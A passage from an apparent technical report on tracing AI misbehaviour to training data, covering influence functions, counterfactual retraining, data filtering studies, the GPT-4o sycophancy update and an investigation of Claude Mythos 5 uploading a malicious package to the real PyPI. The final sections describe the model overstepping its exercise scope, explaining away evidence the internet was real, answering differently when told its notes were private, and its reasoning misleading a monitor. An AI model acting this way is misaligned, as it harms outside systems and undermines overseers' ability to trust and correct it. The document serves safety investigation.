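The predictions are in the right order, but each is a quarter too small. The formula measures the effect of a tiny change in an example's weight and assumes the effect of a larger change is proportional. In fact, each equal reduction in weight has a larger effect than the last. If the number 10 has weight *w* and the others keep weight 1, the mean is (6 + 10*w*) ÷ (3 + *w*). Halving the weight of the 10 lowers the mean by 0.86, but the formula predicts 0.75, and the gap widens as the weight falls further.

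The error comes from the Hessian, which includes the curvature from all four examples even though removing one takes away a quarter of it. Dividing −1.5 by the remaining 0.75 gives the correct −2.

With a million examples, removing one takes away only a millionth of the curvature, so this error is negligible. It becomes significant again when an investigator removes a large group. The predictions for removing 3 and 10 add up to −1.25, but removing both changes the mean by −2.5. In a neural network, the gradients and the curvature also change as the parameters move, so no simple correction factor can fix the estimate.

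### Approximations for large models

The Hessian of a model with a billion parameters has 10¹⁸ entries, which makes it far too large to invert. The simplest approximation, *gradient similarity*, omits the Hessian and compares the gradients of the training example and the behaviour. This can reverse the ranking of training examples. Suppose the gradient of the behaviour is (10, 1), example A has gradient (10, 0) and example B has (0, 5). Without the Hessian, A scores 100 and B scores 5. If the loss has a curvature of 100 along the first parameter and 1 along the second, including the Hessian lowers A's score to 1 and leaves B's at 5. High curvature often means that many examples constrain a parameter, as they would if the parameter affected punctuation, so removing one example hardly changes its value.

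*K-FAC* keeps much of the information about curvature in a form small enough to store. It treats each layer separately and approximates the layer's part of the Hessian as a product of two smaller tables, one calculated from the layer's inputs and the other from the gradients at its outputs. A layer with 1,000 inputs and 1,000 outputs has a million weights, so its part of the Hessian has 10¹² entries, while the two smaller tables have a million each. *EK-FAC* makes another pass through the data to correct K-FAC's estimates of how strongly the loss curves along each of the directions defined by the two tables. *TRAK* and *TrackStar* first compress the gradients with random projections, then estimate the curvature from the correlations between the compressed gradients.

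Even these methods need a lot of computing time. *IF-Guide* (Coalson, Bae and colleagues, 2025) estimates that scoring a billion tokens with EK-FAC on a 1-billion-parameter model takes 145 hours on one H100 chip. At that rate, OLMo's 4.6 trillion training tokens would take about 76 years. The researchers cut the 145 hours to 7.5 by using faster arithmetic and substituting a smaller model. Investigators with a large training set will usually have to narrow it down before scoring it, and if they leave out the real cause, the scores cannot reveal it.

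Researchers judge the approximations by comparing them with actual retraining, often using the *linear datamodeling score*. *Scaling Influence Functions in LLMs through Eigenbasis-Corrected One-Bit Gradient Projection* (2026) uses a version for which the developers of a public toolkit had retrained GPT-2 on 100 different halves of its fine-tuning data. For each half, adding up the influence scores of its examples gives a prediction of the loss on a test passage. The linear datamodeling score is the rank correlation between the predicted and actual losses, averaged over many test passages.

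Because this measure uses ranks, it can miss large errors in the size of the predicted changes. Keeping two of the numbers 1, 2, 3 and 10 gives six possible means. The predictions put these means in the right order, so the rank correlation is 1, yet every predicted change is half the true one. A method with a good score can help an investigator choose which examples to examine first, but its estimates of how much of the behaviour they explain may still be badly wrong.

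### A controlled test on pretraining data

In *Under the Influence*, Sindlinger, Güven and colleagues (2026) tested whether the examples with the highest influence scores contain what the model needed to learn. They trained GPT-2-type models on up to 5.6 billion tokens of text. For each of four grammatical patterns, they also trained a model on the same data minus the sentences their filters identified as containing the pattern. They did the same for facts. For the capital of Poland, for example, they removed sentences that mentioned both Poland and Warsaw, along with many that mentioned only one.

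The filtering clearly lowered accuracy on grammar. One pattern concerned words like "anymore", which need a negative, as in "I'm not playing anymore". The largest model chose the correct sentence of a pair 86 percent of the time when trained on the full data and 54 percent when trained without the pattern, compared with 50 percent for guessing. Filtering lowered accuracy on facts by only 3 to 4 percentage points. The researchers then looked only at questions that the model trained on the full data got right and the model trained on the filtered data got wrong, so that the removed sentences were a plausible source of the answer.

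For these questions, they compared each training sentence's influence on the right answer with its influence on a wrong one. The table shows what percentage of the ten top-ranked sentences contained the pattern or fact, with the best influence method in each case.

| What the model had to know | Top ten sentences containing it |
|---|---|
| "There are few cars", not "There are all cars" | up to 86% |
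| Word order in questions, and words like "anymore" | up to 51% |
| "The boy hurt himself", not "herself" | up to 30% |
| Facts, in a model trained on mixed text | up to 35% |
| Facts, in a model trained on Wikipedia | up to 26% |

Of the three influence methods, K-FAC did best on grammar, TrackStar did best on facts, and gradient similarity was consistently the weakest. BM25, a text search that uses only keywords, found the right sentences every time for "himself" and "herself", matched the best influence method on word order in questions, and did worse on the rest. An investigator should therefore also run BM25, which takes little compute, because an influence method adds little if it does no better.

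Many of the other top-ranked sentences were less directly relevant. For example, "The boy hurt his knee" can support "The boy hurt himself". Of the sentences that K-FAC ranked in the top ten for facts in the Wikipedia model, 19 percent mentioned both names and 66 percent mentioned only one. Some of these may be genuine influences, because a model can get "France" right partly by learning that it is a common answer.

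Others look like a side effect of the method. About 22 percent of the top sentences were fragments without a verb, such as "Buenos Aires, October 23." The researchers divided every gradient by its length to stop a few very large ones from dominating, and they think this gave too much weight to a single name in a very short text.

Sindlinger and colleagues trained each model only once and scored a sample of about 5 million sentences, so results for other models or samples could differ. The problem seems to persist in larger models. Their paper cites a study by Ruis and colleagues of models with 7 and 35 billion parameters, in which documents supporting a fact were among the 500 most influential in only 30 to 55 percent of cases.

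### What an influence score estimates in a deep network

The derivation assumes that training has reached a minimum and that the loss curves upwards in every direction around it. Developers usually stop training a large network before it reaches a minimum, and the loss may be flat or curve downwards in some directions, in which case the formula no longer holds. The usual remedy is *damping*, which adds a constant to the curvature in every direction. If the true curvature in one direction is 0.01 and the constant is 0.1, the estimated effect along that direction is 11 times smaller than without damping. The size of an influence score can therefore depend heavily on the constant the investigator chooses.

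These changes alter what the score measures. *Where's the Indirect Evidence?* (2026), following an analysis by Bae and colleagues, interprets it as the trained model's response when one example gets more weight. In that analysis, the model adjusts to the new weight while its other outputs and its parameters stay close to what they were. Training from scratch without the example could produce a different result, because another example might teach the model the same thing. An influence score is therefore only indirect evidence of whether the harm would have happened without certain data.

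Several studies have found influence functions fragile, numerically unstable or inaccurate in larger networks, as Li and colleagues note in their account of RepT. But influence scores may disagree with retraining partly because the result of retraining depends on chance. Suppose removing one example changes *f* by 0.001 on average, while *f* varies by about 0.05 between runs on identical data. The difference would reach twice its standard error only after about 20,000 retrainings with the example and 20,000 without it. So there may be no practical way to check the score of a single example in a large dataset, though groups of examples can have effects large enough to measure.

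### Behaviour spread over many examples

Coalson and colleagues trained a model with 160 million parameters on a billion tokens of web text, scored every document for its influence on toxic replies, then removed the highest-scoring documents as a group and trained again from scratch. Removing up to 10 percent of the data reduced toxicity by at most 10 percent. Removing half the data reduced it by a third but made the model noticeably worse at predicting ordinary text.

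The researchers attribute part of this to the scores. Many high-scoring documents were full of punctuation and words like "the", which toxic and harmless replies share, and a long document may contain only one toxic sentence. They therefore subtracted each document's influence on harmless replies and scored single tokens instead of whole documents. They also trained new models to make the selected tokens less likely, rather than only removing them. The new models were up to ten times less toxic than ordinary ones, although the researchers had selected only 2 percent of the tokens. This shows the scores can be used to find tokens worth intervening on. It is weaker evidence about what made the original model toxic, because training against a token does more than leaving it out.

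Better attribution scores may not help if thousands of examples each contribute a little. Rosser and Lee, in *data filtering works a lot worse than you would expect*, fine-tuned an OLMo model and looked for the training examples behind behaviours such as using bold text, presenting both sides of an issue and telling users that their feelings are valid. Across several attribution methods, removing the top-ranked examples generally reduced these behaviours no more than removing the same number at random. Many of the behaviours also appeared after training on coding problems alone. The researchers suspect that the model had already learned them and that almost any fine-tuning as an assistant would bring them out, in which case no small set of fine-tuning examples is responsible.

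Luo, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *From Reweighting to Rewriting*, argue that influential examples can matter even when removing them does little. They studied whether four models with 1 to 7 billion parameters admit that a question has no known answer. They used EK-FAC to select the 2.5 percent of fine-tuning examples predicted to encourage such admissions most, and the 2.5 percent predicted to discourage them most. Deleting the examples or doubling their weight had weak and inconsistent effects, sometimes the opposite of those predicted. When the researchers kept the requests but replaced the replies with admissions of ignorance, the models admitted ignorance much more often. Replacing the replies with confident answers had the opposite effect. Rewriting the same number of random examples generally had a smaller effect.

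The researchers repeated the experiment with refusals of harmful requests in OLMo 2 7B. The table gives scores on two safety tests (higher is safer) for the examples that EK-FAC predicted would most encourage refusal.

| Change to the training examples | WJB-Harmful, selected | WJB-Harmful, random | HarmBench, selected | HarmBench, random |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0.792 | 0.792 | 0.841 | 0.841 |
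| Deleted | 0.784 | 0.763 | 0.825 | 0.806 |
| Replies rewritten to refuse | 0.880 | 0.795 | 0.859 | 0.844 |
| Replies rewritten to comply | 0.334 | 0.346 | 0.416 | 0.631 |

Rewriting examples clearly has more effect than deleting them, but the choice of examples does not always make much difference. On WJB-Harmful, rewriting random replies so that they complied did almost as much damage as rewriting the selected ones. Rewriting the selected replies so that they refused also lowered the XSTest score from 0.516 to 0.252, because the model refused more harmless requests.

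For someone explaining an incident, this only partly answers the doubts about influence scores. Suppose an example's original reply raises a behaviour by 0.1, and a rewritten reply would lower it by 3. Deleting the example changes the behaviour by −0.1 and rewriting it by −3.1, nearly all of which comes from the new reply. Luo and colleagues acknowledge that rewriting does not test an influence score's prediction. A developer repairing a model can use their result directly, but an investigator still has to show that the original replies contributed to the harm.

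### Attribution in reinforcement learning

Reinforcement learning makes attribution harder because the model generates its own training examples and changes throughout the process. Nautiyal (2026), in *Which Rollout Taught It That?*, planted a habit with a known cause to test whether attribution could find that cause. A model with 1.5 billion parameters first learned from ten written examples to answer the made-up word "frobnitz" with "QZXBT". It was then trained with reinforcement learning for 1,000 steps. During the first 200 steps, a random half of the attempts could earn a large bonus for containing "QZXBT". In an earlier, closely matched experiment, leaving out the attempts that had earned the bonus lowered the habit by 15 to 35 percentage points, while leaving out the same number of other attempts had no effect. The bonus was therefore a cause of the habit, so a good attribution method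 should have found the attempts that received it.

The methods identified attempts that had received the bonus about as well as a ranking by gradient size alone, which uses no information about "QZXBT". Between 38 and 42 percent of the attempts the methods ranked highest had received the bonus, against about 9 percent by chance. The bonus produces large gradients whatever behaviour it rewards, because the training method, GRPO, compares several attempts at the same task. If four attempts all score 0, none is better than average and the model does not change. If one earns a bonus of 8, the average is 2 and the standard deviation is about 3.5, so that attempt gets a weight of 1.7 and the others −0.6 each.

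The methods had mainly identified the steps in which the model was learning something. Nautiyal had recorded one gradient per step, so every attempt in a step received the same score. Among the early steps, no method did better than chance at picking out the attempts with the bonus.

Recording a gradient for every attempt had limited benefit. Attempts containing "QZXBT" were also more fluent, meaning the model gave their words a higher probability, and ranking by fluency alone did at least as well as the attribution methods. After correcting for fluency, Nautiyal used AUC to measure how well the gradient's direction separated attempts with the habit from those without it. The AUC was 0.49, 0.62 and 0.63 in three training runs, where 0.5 is chance. When Nautiyal generated new attempts from the model from the second run, the AUC fell from 0.62 to 0.53. A single run could therefore have suggested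 either that the gradient's direction helps identify the habit or that it doesn't. The study used one small model, so larger models may behave differently.

*Learning from the Right Rollouts* (2026) is more encouraging. It uses attribution during reinforcement learning to filter out attempts that reach a correct answer through spurious reasoning. However, a filter can improve training on average without reliably identifying the attempts that led to one particular behaviour, which an investigator needs to do.

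One of Nautiyal's measurements did hold in all three runs. The gradient for the "QZXBT" tokens alone pointed in a similar direction to a target built from places where the model had written the word itself, with cosine similarities of 0.11 to 0.30. When the target instead used "QZXBT" pasted at the start of a reply, the similarity was close to zero or negative. An investigator should therefore calculate *f* from the exact tokens of the harmful action in the original record, not from a shortened or reworded version. The text of the training attempts matters just as much. Nautiyal's training logs held only hashes of the attempts, so the analysis of single attempts had to use newly generated ones instead of those used in training.

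## Confirming a training cause by retraining

Attribution methods such as influence estimates give an investigator a list of suspect examples. The most direct way to check the list is *counterfactual retraining*, in which the developer retrains the model with those examples removed or changed and compares how often the two versions misbehave. In the case of the deleted backups, the list might include scored coding attempts in which the agent had deleted files without permission. If those attempts contributed to the behavior, a version trained without them should delete backups less often.

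Retraining is the strongest test of a training cause because the investigator controls what differs. Longer tasks or new tools may have been introduced in the same period of training that destructive attempts became common, and the investigator can't separate their effects from the records alone. If two training runs differ only in the suspect examples, any difference in behaviour comes from those examples or from chance.

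The developer can change the examples in three ways, and each tests something different:

- Removing them tests whether the behaviour depended on them, given everything else in the data.
- Adding them to data that lacks them tests whether they can produce the behaviour.
- Rewriting them, for instance by giving the destructive attempts a low score, keeps the amount and subject of the data the same, but the result also includes the effect of the new content.

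Removing training examples and adding them can give conflicting results about what caused a habit. If two groups of examples each teach the same habit, removing one group changes little, while adding either group to clean data produces the habit.

Removing examples also leaves less data, which can affect behaviour on its own. *Alignment Forecasting* (2026) controls for this by also training on a random half of the data. In an automated audit of fine-tuned versions of GPT-4.1, the misalignment score rose by 0.13 after training on all the data, by 0.09 after training with the suspect examples filtered out, and by 0.21 after training on the random half. The developer therefore needs to compare a targeted removal with a random removal of the same size, or replace the missing examples with neutral ones.

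### Repeating only part of the training

Developers can rarely afford to train a large model from scratch to explain one incident. They can instead repeat every stage with a smaller model, but it may be unable to do what the large one did. They can also branch from a late checkpoint, which means taking the weights saved just before the suspect examples came in and continuing training once with the examples and once without. Repeating only the fine-tuning is the same method with the branch between two training stages. A branch can't remove anything the model learned before that point, so the investigator should first check that the checkpoint doesn't already misbehave.

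In *Probe-Based Data Attribution*, Xiao and Aranguri (2026) repeated one training stage of the open model OLMo 2 7B. The stage used 378,341 *preference pairs*, each with a request, an accepted reply and a rejected one. Training makes the accepted reply more likely relative to the rejected one. Before this stage, the model almost never complied with harmful requests. Afterwards, it complied 7.63 percent of the time when the request ended with a harmless instruction such as "no more than 50 words".

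Xiao and Aranguri ranked the pairs by comparing activations. Many of the top pairs contained a harmful request, with the reply that complied wrongly labelled as the accepted one. Other language models had written the replies and GPT-4o had graded them, so nobody had planted these pairs. Xiao and Aranguri then repeated the training stage with some pairs removed or their labels switched. The table gives the percentage of replies that were harmful, based on 100 replies to each of 120 test prompts.

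| Change | 3,000 pairs | 12,000 pairs | 30,000 pairs |
|---|---|---|---|
| Random pairs removed | 6.78 | 8.18 | 6.67 |
| Suspect pairs removed | 5.13 | 3.30 | 2.86 |
| Random pairs switched | 7.68 | 5.16 | 4.96 |
| Suspect pairs switched | 6.38 | 6.33 | 1.66 |

Removing 30,000 suspect pairs, about 8 percent of the data, cut the rate by more than half, while removing random pairs made little difference. This is good evidence that the suspect pairs contributed to the behaviour. The result for switched labels is harder to interpret, because switching the labels on 30,000 random pairs also lowered the rate, to 4.96 percent. Part of the drop to 1.66 percent may therefore not depend on which pairs the researchers chose.

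The changes also had side effects. The model refused 6.8 percent of harmless requests before the changes, 9.2 percent after the removal of 30,000 suspect pairs, and 11.2 percent after switching. Switching also lowered the model's score on school maths problems from 72.5 to 68.2 percent. An investigator should measure such side effects, because a model that refuses more requests of every kind will also do less harm.

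In another test, the researchers used a variant of their ranking to find the four models whose replies were most over-represented among the suspects. Removing every pair from those models lowered the rate to 1.17 percent. The best description of the cause may be "replies from these four models", although the removal also took out many pairs unrelated to harmful requests.

### Filtering and adding pretraining text

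If the suspect examples are in the pretraining text, the developer has to repeat much more of the training. Several groups have done so with models small enough to train more than once.

For *Enhancing Model Safety through Pretraining Data Filtering* (2025), Chen, Tucker and colleagues trained pairs of models at Anthropic, one with text about chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons and one without it. They drew the filtered training set from a larger pool, so both models in a pair had the same number of examples. Filtering lowered accuracy on multiple-choice questions about hazardous knowledge from 33.7 to 30.8 percent. Guessing would give 25 percent, so accuracy above chance fell by a third. Other abilities did not fall significantly. The researchers describe the model's size only as "medium".

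They also added a second filter, the one that had best recognised hazardous documents written for the purpose. Models trained on the text that passed both filters scored slightly higher on the hazardous questions than models trained on all the text. A removal test can therefore fail to confirm a real cause because the filter missed the relevant text.

O'Brien, Casper and colleagues (2025), in *Deep Ignorance*, found a larger effect in models with 6.9 billion parameters trained on 550 billion tokens. They removed every document containing at least two terms from a list related to biological weapons, which was 8.42 percent of the documents in the main stage of pretraining and 9.36 percent in the final stage. They then trained slightly longer on the remaining text to make up the difference. The average score on two tests of hazardous biology fell from 39.66 to 29.90 percent, while the average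 on general tests barely changed, from 56.05 to 55.53 percent.

The researchers first had to fix the test, because a model could do well on the original questions without knowing any biology. Always choosing the longest answer gave 46 percent accuracy. For one of their two tests, they excluded questions that other models could answer from the options alone.

Fine-tuning the filtered models for 10,000 steps on about 300 million tokens of the kind of text they had missed did not easily restore the missing knowledge. Fine-tuning on ordinary Wikipedia text left their hazardous knowledge unchanged, but it quickly undid the effect of a method that suppresses such knowledge after pretraining. The filtered models could still use hazardous information when the prompt contained it. This matters to an investigator because an agent with a search tool may have acted on knowledge that did not come from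 any training example.

Dispositions respond differently. *Alignment Pretraining* (Tice, Radmard and colleagues, 2026) compares four models of 6.9 billion parameters, pretrained on different amounts of text about AI systems behaving well or badly. The first was trained on all the text. The second was trained on what remained after a filter removed AI-related text, which made up 9.3 percent of the main pretraining data. The other two were trained on all the text plus about 1 percent artificial documents about AI systems in difficult situations. In one model's documents the AI systems chose the misaligned action, and in the other's they chose the aligned action. The table shows how often each model chose the misaligned option when later given scenarios with one aligned and one misaligned option.

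| Pretraining text | Scenarios covered by the added documents | Other scenarios |
|---|---|---|
| All text | 45% | 40% |
| AI-related text filtered out | 31% | 22% |
| Documents about misaligned AI added | 51% | 40% |
| Documents about aligned AI added | 9% | 6% |

The documents about aligned AI had by far the largest effect, which extended to scenarios the documents didn't cover. The evidence that stories of misbehaving AI cause misbehaviour is weaker. The filter removed general discussion of AI along with the negative stories, so either removal could explain the drop from 45 to 31 percent. Adding documents about misaligned AI raised the rate by only 6 points, to about what a model would get by guessing, and made no difference in the other scenarios.

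All four models then went through the same fine-tuning and preference training. With a system prompt asking for helpful, honest and harmless conduct, the model trained on all the text chose the misaligned option 34 percent of the time, and the one with added documents about aligned AI did so 9 percent of the time. But the model trained on extra documents about misaligned AI now did better than the model without them. An investigator who compared only the finished models would have concluded that those documents improved the model's conduct. Tice and colleagues suggest that including more examples of bad behaviour early in training may make that behaviour easier for later training to target.

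Pretraining on aligned examples also gave no protection against emergent misalignment. Nadaf notes that all four models still developed it after narrow fine-tuning.

The study offers some support for using late branches as a substitute for full retraining. When the researchers added documents about aligned AI only in the last 1 percent of pretraining, the model chose the misaligned option 15.2 percent of the time after all later training, compared with 13.2 percent when they added them throughout. A late branch works for adding text, but removing text from only the last 1 percent would leave whatever the model had already learned from similar text.

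### How many trainings a comparison needs

Suppose a developer retrains the agent without the suspect coding attempts and runs both versions 60 times. The agent deletes the backups in 12 runs with the attempts in its training data and in 4 runs without them, or 20 and 6.7 percent. The difference is 13.3 percentage points. Its standard error is

√(0.2 × 0.8 ÷ 60 + 0.067 × 0.933 ÷ 60) ≈ 0.061

Multiplying by 1.96 gives a margin of about 12 points, so the 95 percent confidence interval runs from about 1 to 25 points.

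This interval covers only the variation between runs of these two particular models. Training twice on identical data can also produce models that behave differently, because a random *seed* determines things like the order of the examples. *Fine-Tuning Lowers Safety and Disrupts Evaluation Consistency* (2025) measured this by fine-tuning models five times with different seeds. In the most extreme case, a small Llama model's harmfulness score ranged from 0.73 to 0.82, although some of that range came from chance in sampling its replies. According to Nadaf, Schreiber and Goldstein tried to reproduce emergent misalignment in 12 open models, and only two became misaligned consistently across seeds.

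Suppose the agent's true deletion rate varies between trainings with a standard deviation of 5 points. This adds 5 × √2 ≈ 7.1 points of uncertainty to the difference between one training of each kind. The combined standard error is √(6.1² + 7.1²) ≈ 9.3 points, and the interval now runs from about −5 to 32 points. If each model were run 6,000 times instead of 60 and the observed rates stayed the same, the interval would still include zero. With five trainings of each kind and 60 runs of each model, the interval would shrink to about 5 to 22 points, provided the spread between trainings is known.

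A simpler calculation doesn't require estimating the spread. If the suspect attempts made no difference, a version trained with them would still have a higher rate than one trained without them half the time. With three versions of each kind, there are 20 equally likely ways to divide the six results into two groups of three, so the versions trained with the suspect attempts would have the three highest rates only 5 percent of the time.

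Few published studies meet this standard. Tice and colleagues trained each version once, and their error bars cover only variation across eight wordings of the questions. They also started their unfiltered model from the unfiltered pretraining run in *Deep Ignorance*, so if that run was unusual, it would distort the comparisons in both studies. In Xiao and Aranguri's experiment, the reported intervals reflect differences between prompts. The three random removals roughly show how much results vary between trainings. Their results ranged from 6.67 to 8.18 percent, a spread much smaller than the effect of removing the suspect pairs.

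Repeating pretraining is expensive. Each of Tice and colleagues' runs took about 20,000 hours of H100 chip time. At the $2.50 an hour that Xiao and Aranguri assume, one run costs about $50,000, and ten runs, five of each kind, cost about $500,000. The models in these runs were far smaller than those in commercial products.

### The GPT-4o update and combined causes

A behaviour can also result from several changes that would each have been harmless alone. In April 2025, OpenAI released an update to GPT-4o that made the model *sycophantic*. It flattered users, validated their doubts and encouraged impulsive decisions. The company began withdrawing the update three days later.

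OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) attributes the sycophancy to a combination of changes, including new ways of using feedback, memory and more recent data. One change was an additional reward based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings, which can favour agreeable replies. OpenAI believes the changes together weakened the main reward signal, which had been limiting sycophancy.

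OpenAI calls this an "early assessment", and the evidence it gives is limited. It had tested the changes individually before combining them, and each had looked beneficial. But it had no launch test for sycophancy, so the good results on other measures are little help in identifying which change caused the problem. Some expert testers had felt that the model's behaviour was slightly off. OpenAI had seen memory make sycophancy worse in some cases but had no evidence of a broad effect.

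OpenAI does not report retraining the model with just one of the changes left out. Going back to the earlier version undid all the changes at once, which supports the conclusion that the update was to blame but does not show which part of it was responsible. The explanation is plausible, since rewarding approval would likely encourage flattery, but it remains a hypothesis about how the changes worked together.

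Testing changes separately can miss such a cause. Suppose the main reward scores an honest reply 1 point higher than a flattering one, and each of three changes reduces that lead by 0.4. With one change, the honest reply still scores 0.6 higher, and with two it scores 0.2 higher. With all three, the flattering reply scores 0.2 higher. Each change passes when tested alone, yet removing any one of them from the final version would fix the problem. It makes no sense to ask what percentage of the flattery each change caused.

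Leaving out one change at a time would find this cause with four versions of the model, one trained with the full update and three that each omit one change. As with correlated cues in an input, this method would fail if either of two changes alone were enough to cause the flattery. Testing every combination of the three changes takes eight versions, or 40 training runs if each version is trained with five seeds.

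OpenAI gave a more specific explanation for a later, less harmful problem. *Where the goblins came from* (2026) describes how its models increasingly used goblins and other creatures in metaphors. According to The Decoder's *ChatGPT's goblin obsession may be hilarious*, the company traced this to a reward used to train the "Nerdy" personality. That personality produced 2.5 percent of responses but 66.7 percent of the mentions of goblins, so mentions were about 78 times as frequent in its responses as in others. This concentration is much clearer evidence of a single source than anything in the GPT-4o account, but it is still a correlation. The habit had also spread to other personalities during training, so removing the reward later would not necessarily remove the habit.

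### When removal changes nothing

If the behaviour persists after retraining without the suspect examples, those examples may not have been the cause, or the cause may extend beyond the examples that look harmful.

*Examining the Impact of Data and Training Methods* (2026) describes an experiment in which a student model wrote replies and learned from a misaligned teacher's guidance on them. The researchers removed misaligned or incoherent replies before they could affect the training, keeping 80 to 85 percent of the total. After training, the Llama model's misalignment was 39.6 percent with the filter and 39.3 percent without it, and two other models also showed almost no difference. The teacher's influence had evidently come through replies that looked acceptable.

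*Filtering Harmful Actions Isn't Enough* (2026) found a similar result in agents trained on data from a model that had been told to act harmfully. Filtering out the harmful actions did not remove the resulting misalignment. The remaining actions may carry the tendency in their wording or in the order of the agent's tool calls, but the study doesn't establish which. To test whether such a source caused the behavior, the investigator has to replace everything from that source, including the parts that look harmless.

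O'Brien and colleagues suspect that removing training data generally works better for knowledge than for dispositions. A precise fact comes from a few documents, while a tendency such as toxicity requires no exact information and can emerge from many sources. Other researchers found that filtering toxic text sometimes makes models easier to manipulate into harmful replies. Tice and colleagues' results only partly fit this pattern, because filtering did change their models' choices, though much less than adding good examples did.

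Most people outside the developer can't run these tests. Xiao and Aranguri chose OLMo because they considered it the only recent, competitive family of open models with published post-training data and intermediate checkpoints. Stella Biderman, who worked on *Deep Ignorance*, told Fortune (*Worried AI could teach people to build bioweapons*, 2025) that companies such as OpenAI and Anthropic have the resources for such studies but avoid disclosing details of their pretraining, partly for competitive reasons and partly because of copyright risks. Outsiders can test whether a kind of example produces the behaviour in an open model, but only the developer can find out whether it did so in the model that caused the incident.

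## How Anthropic investigated Claude Mythos 5's malicious package

In September 2026, Anthropic used most of the methods described so far to investigate why its model Claude Mythos 5 had published malicious software on the real internet. The company had the transcripts, the weights and the training data. It could describe the behaviour in detail and found training that reduces it, but did not find a single root cause.

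### The incident and the first explanation

In a security exercise, Mythos 5 had to break into a fictional company's systems and retrieve a hidden piece of data. According to the prompt, the model had no internet access, but a mistake in the set-up, which an outside partner had built, gave it access. The model uploaded a malicious package to PyPI, the public repository that supplies most Python software, expecting its fictional target to install it. Fifteen outside systems installed it instead, and the model used login details that one of them leaked to enter a security company's live database. PyPI removed the package within an hour. Anthropic believes that all 15 systems belonged to security companies that install new packages in isolated environments to inspect them.

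On July 30, Anthropic described this and two other incidents as closer to operational failures. It said the models appeared to have attacked real targets because they believed the targets were part of a simulation. Its evidence was the chain of thought, in which Mythos 5 regularly called the internet simulated. By September, Anthropic thought it should not have made such strong claims "based solely on what Claude said it believed".

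The company now attributes the behaviour to *biased reasoning*, which means interpreting evidence selectively in ways that justify an action, and *recklessness*, which means a willingness to continue a task even when this could do harm. Tests can help distinguish this explanation from the earlier one. If the model had made an honest mistake, evidence that the internet was real should have changed its conclusion and then its actions.

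Anthropic's first search for incidents was also incomplete. It covered about 141,000 transcripts but missed a set containing a fourth incident, which the company found after assembling transcripts for METR in August. Anthropic then scanned about 481 million transcripts for signs of internet access and had Claude review the 9.2 million that the scan flagged. This search found the four known incidents and no others as serious. Finding the known incidents is a limited test of the search, because a search that misses half of all incidents would still find all four about 6 percent of the time. The known incidents may also have influenced what Anthropic searched for.

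### Evidence that the model explained away

To find out whether Mythos 5 could recognise signs of the real internet, Anthropic showed separate copies of the model each tool output from the incident, without the rest of the record. The copies judged 79 percent of the outputs to be evidence of a real system. During the incident, the model clearly recognised such evidence in its chain of thought in only three cases, about 1 percent of actions. It described the outputs as part of the simulation 72 percent of the time and didn't address the question in the other 27 percent. In one of the three cases, the model wrote in its next step that uploading to the real PyPI would not be okay, but then said it was fairly confident the internet was simulated.

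These figures are not fully comparable, because Anthropic asked the copies the question directly, while the original model had to raise it unprompted. But this difference explains little of the gap, because when the original model took a position, it called the evidence simulated about 65 times as often as it called it real.

The missing context may matter more. According to the prompt, the original model had no internet access, so it had good reason to doubt any single sign that the internet was real. Suppose it started with odds of 99 to 1 in favour of a simulation, and each output was four times as likely on the real internet as in a simulation. After four independent outputs, the odds would favour the real internet by 256 to 99. Hundreds of outputs should therefore have outweighed the prompt, unless the model reasoned that one very elaborate simulation could produce them all. It did raise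 this possibility in its chain of thought, but never tested it systematically after going online.

Anthropic also interrupted the record at many points and asked the model whether its actions might affect real systems. Shortly after committing to the upload, the model acknowledged this possibility in up to 88 percent of its answers. The rate fell to about 15 percent by action 250 of 1,881 and was near zero when the model published the package at around action 1,400. By then the model had received more evidence that the internet was real, so the evidence alone does not explain the drop.

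The rate jumped back to about 40 percent after the surrounding software replaced the model's history with a summary for the second time. This suggests that something in the accumulated text had helped sustain the claim that everything was simulated. But the first summary had the opposite effect, so replacing the history does not reliably remove such a bias.

Some answers also depended on who the model thought would read them. The model acknowledged possible harm 27 percent of the time when Anthropic described the question as a private note, compared with 13 percent otherwise. When the model admitted some chance of harm, Anthropic asked why it was continuing. In 56 percent of these cases, it went back to claiming that its environment was certainly simulated. It stopped or limited its actions in only 7 percent. In one exchange, it lowered its estimate that the target was real from 5 percent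 to between 1 and 2 percent without any new evidence.

The model's reasoning also misled one of Anthropic's monitors, which reviews transcripts after the event. The monitor flagged about 1 percent of the model's actions when it could read the chain of thought, and about 50 percent when Anthropic removed the reasoning from the transcripts.

### Changing the evidence and the rules

Anthropic then edited the record and ran the model again from points before the harmful actions.

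| Change to the record | Result |
|---|---|
| Signs of a real system, added just before the model committed to the upload | It said the target might be real in 88% of reruns, up from about 11%, but still acted outside the exercise in about 45% |
| A line stating that the host was live on the public internet and not a replica | It never uploaded the package by the original route, but looked for a simulated way to upload it in 22% |
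| A reminder that only systems named in the task were in scope, as the latest message | It stopped immediately in 90% |
| The same reminder one, two or three turns earlier | It stopped in 55%, 45% and 40% |
| No reminder | It never stopped |

These results count against the July explanation, because a model acting on a sincere belief should have become more cautious as its doubts grew. They also do not fit complete indifference, because the explicit statement stopped the original plan. They fit better with a model that continues as long as it can interpret the evidence in a way that makes continuing acceptable. In one rerun, it wrote "looks like the real index… or a very complete simulation… proceeding regardless".

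However, the 88 percent includes hedged answers, so in many of those reruns the model may still have thought it was more likely to be in a simulation. When Anthropic asked afterwards whether real people or systems might be affected, the model said they would or might be in 17 percent of reruns with added signs of reality and 10 percent without them, and the error bars overlap. The explicit statement is also hard to interpret because it mentioned the exercise's simulated network, so the model may have read it as a message from the organisers about the rules. Stating the same fact without mentioning the exercise would help to rule this out.

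Anthropic calls the influence of the model's own earlier actions a "momentum effect". The percentages for the reminder are consistent with 20 reruns in each condition. If there were 20, the drop from 90 to 40 percent is unlikely to be chance, but the drop from 45 to 40 percent is a difference of only one rerun. Moving the reminder earlier also made it look as if the model had ignored it for several turns. To test whether distance alone weakens the reminder, an investigator could put harmless turns after it instead.

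### What the internal readings add

Anthropic next used natural language autoencoders, which describe activations in ordinary English, to check whether the model's activations matched its statements. In 234 actions, the model explicitly referred to the environment as simulated. For 44 of these (19 percent), the descriptions included some sign that the environment was real, although the surrounding text contained no doubt that it was simulated.

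A second tool, the *template lens*, measures how closely an activation resembles the average activation before a particular word. In sentences that described the environment as simulated, scores for words of uncertainty such as "perhaps" were elevated at 11.6 percent of token positions, compared with 8.2 percent in a matched control.

Anthropic calls these results inconclusive on their own. The autoencoder can produce made-up details, and the lens only gives scores for single words. Anthropic also does not report how often the descriptions present things as real when the model is actually in a simulation, so the 44 cases have no comparison. One description presented a cryptocurrency wallet as real and funded, but a description of a working wallet inside a simulation might read the same way.

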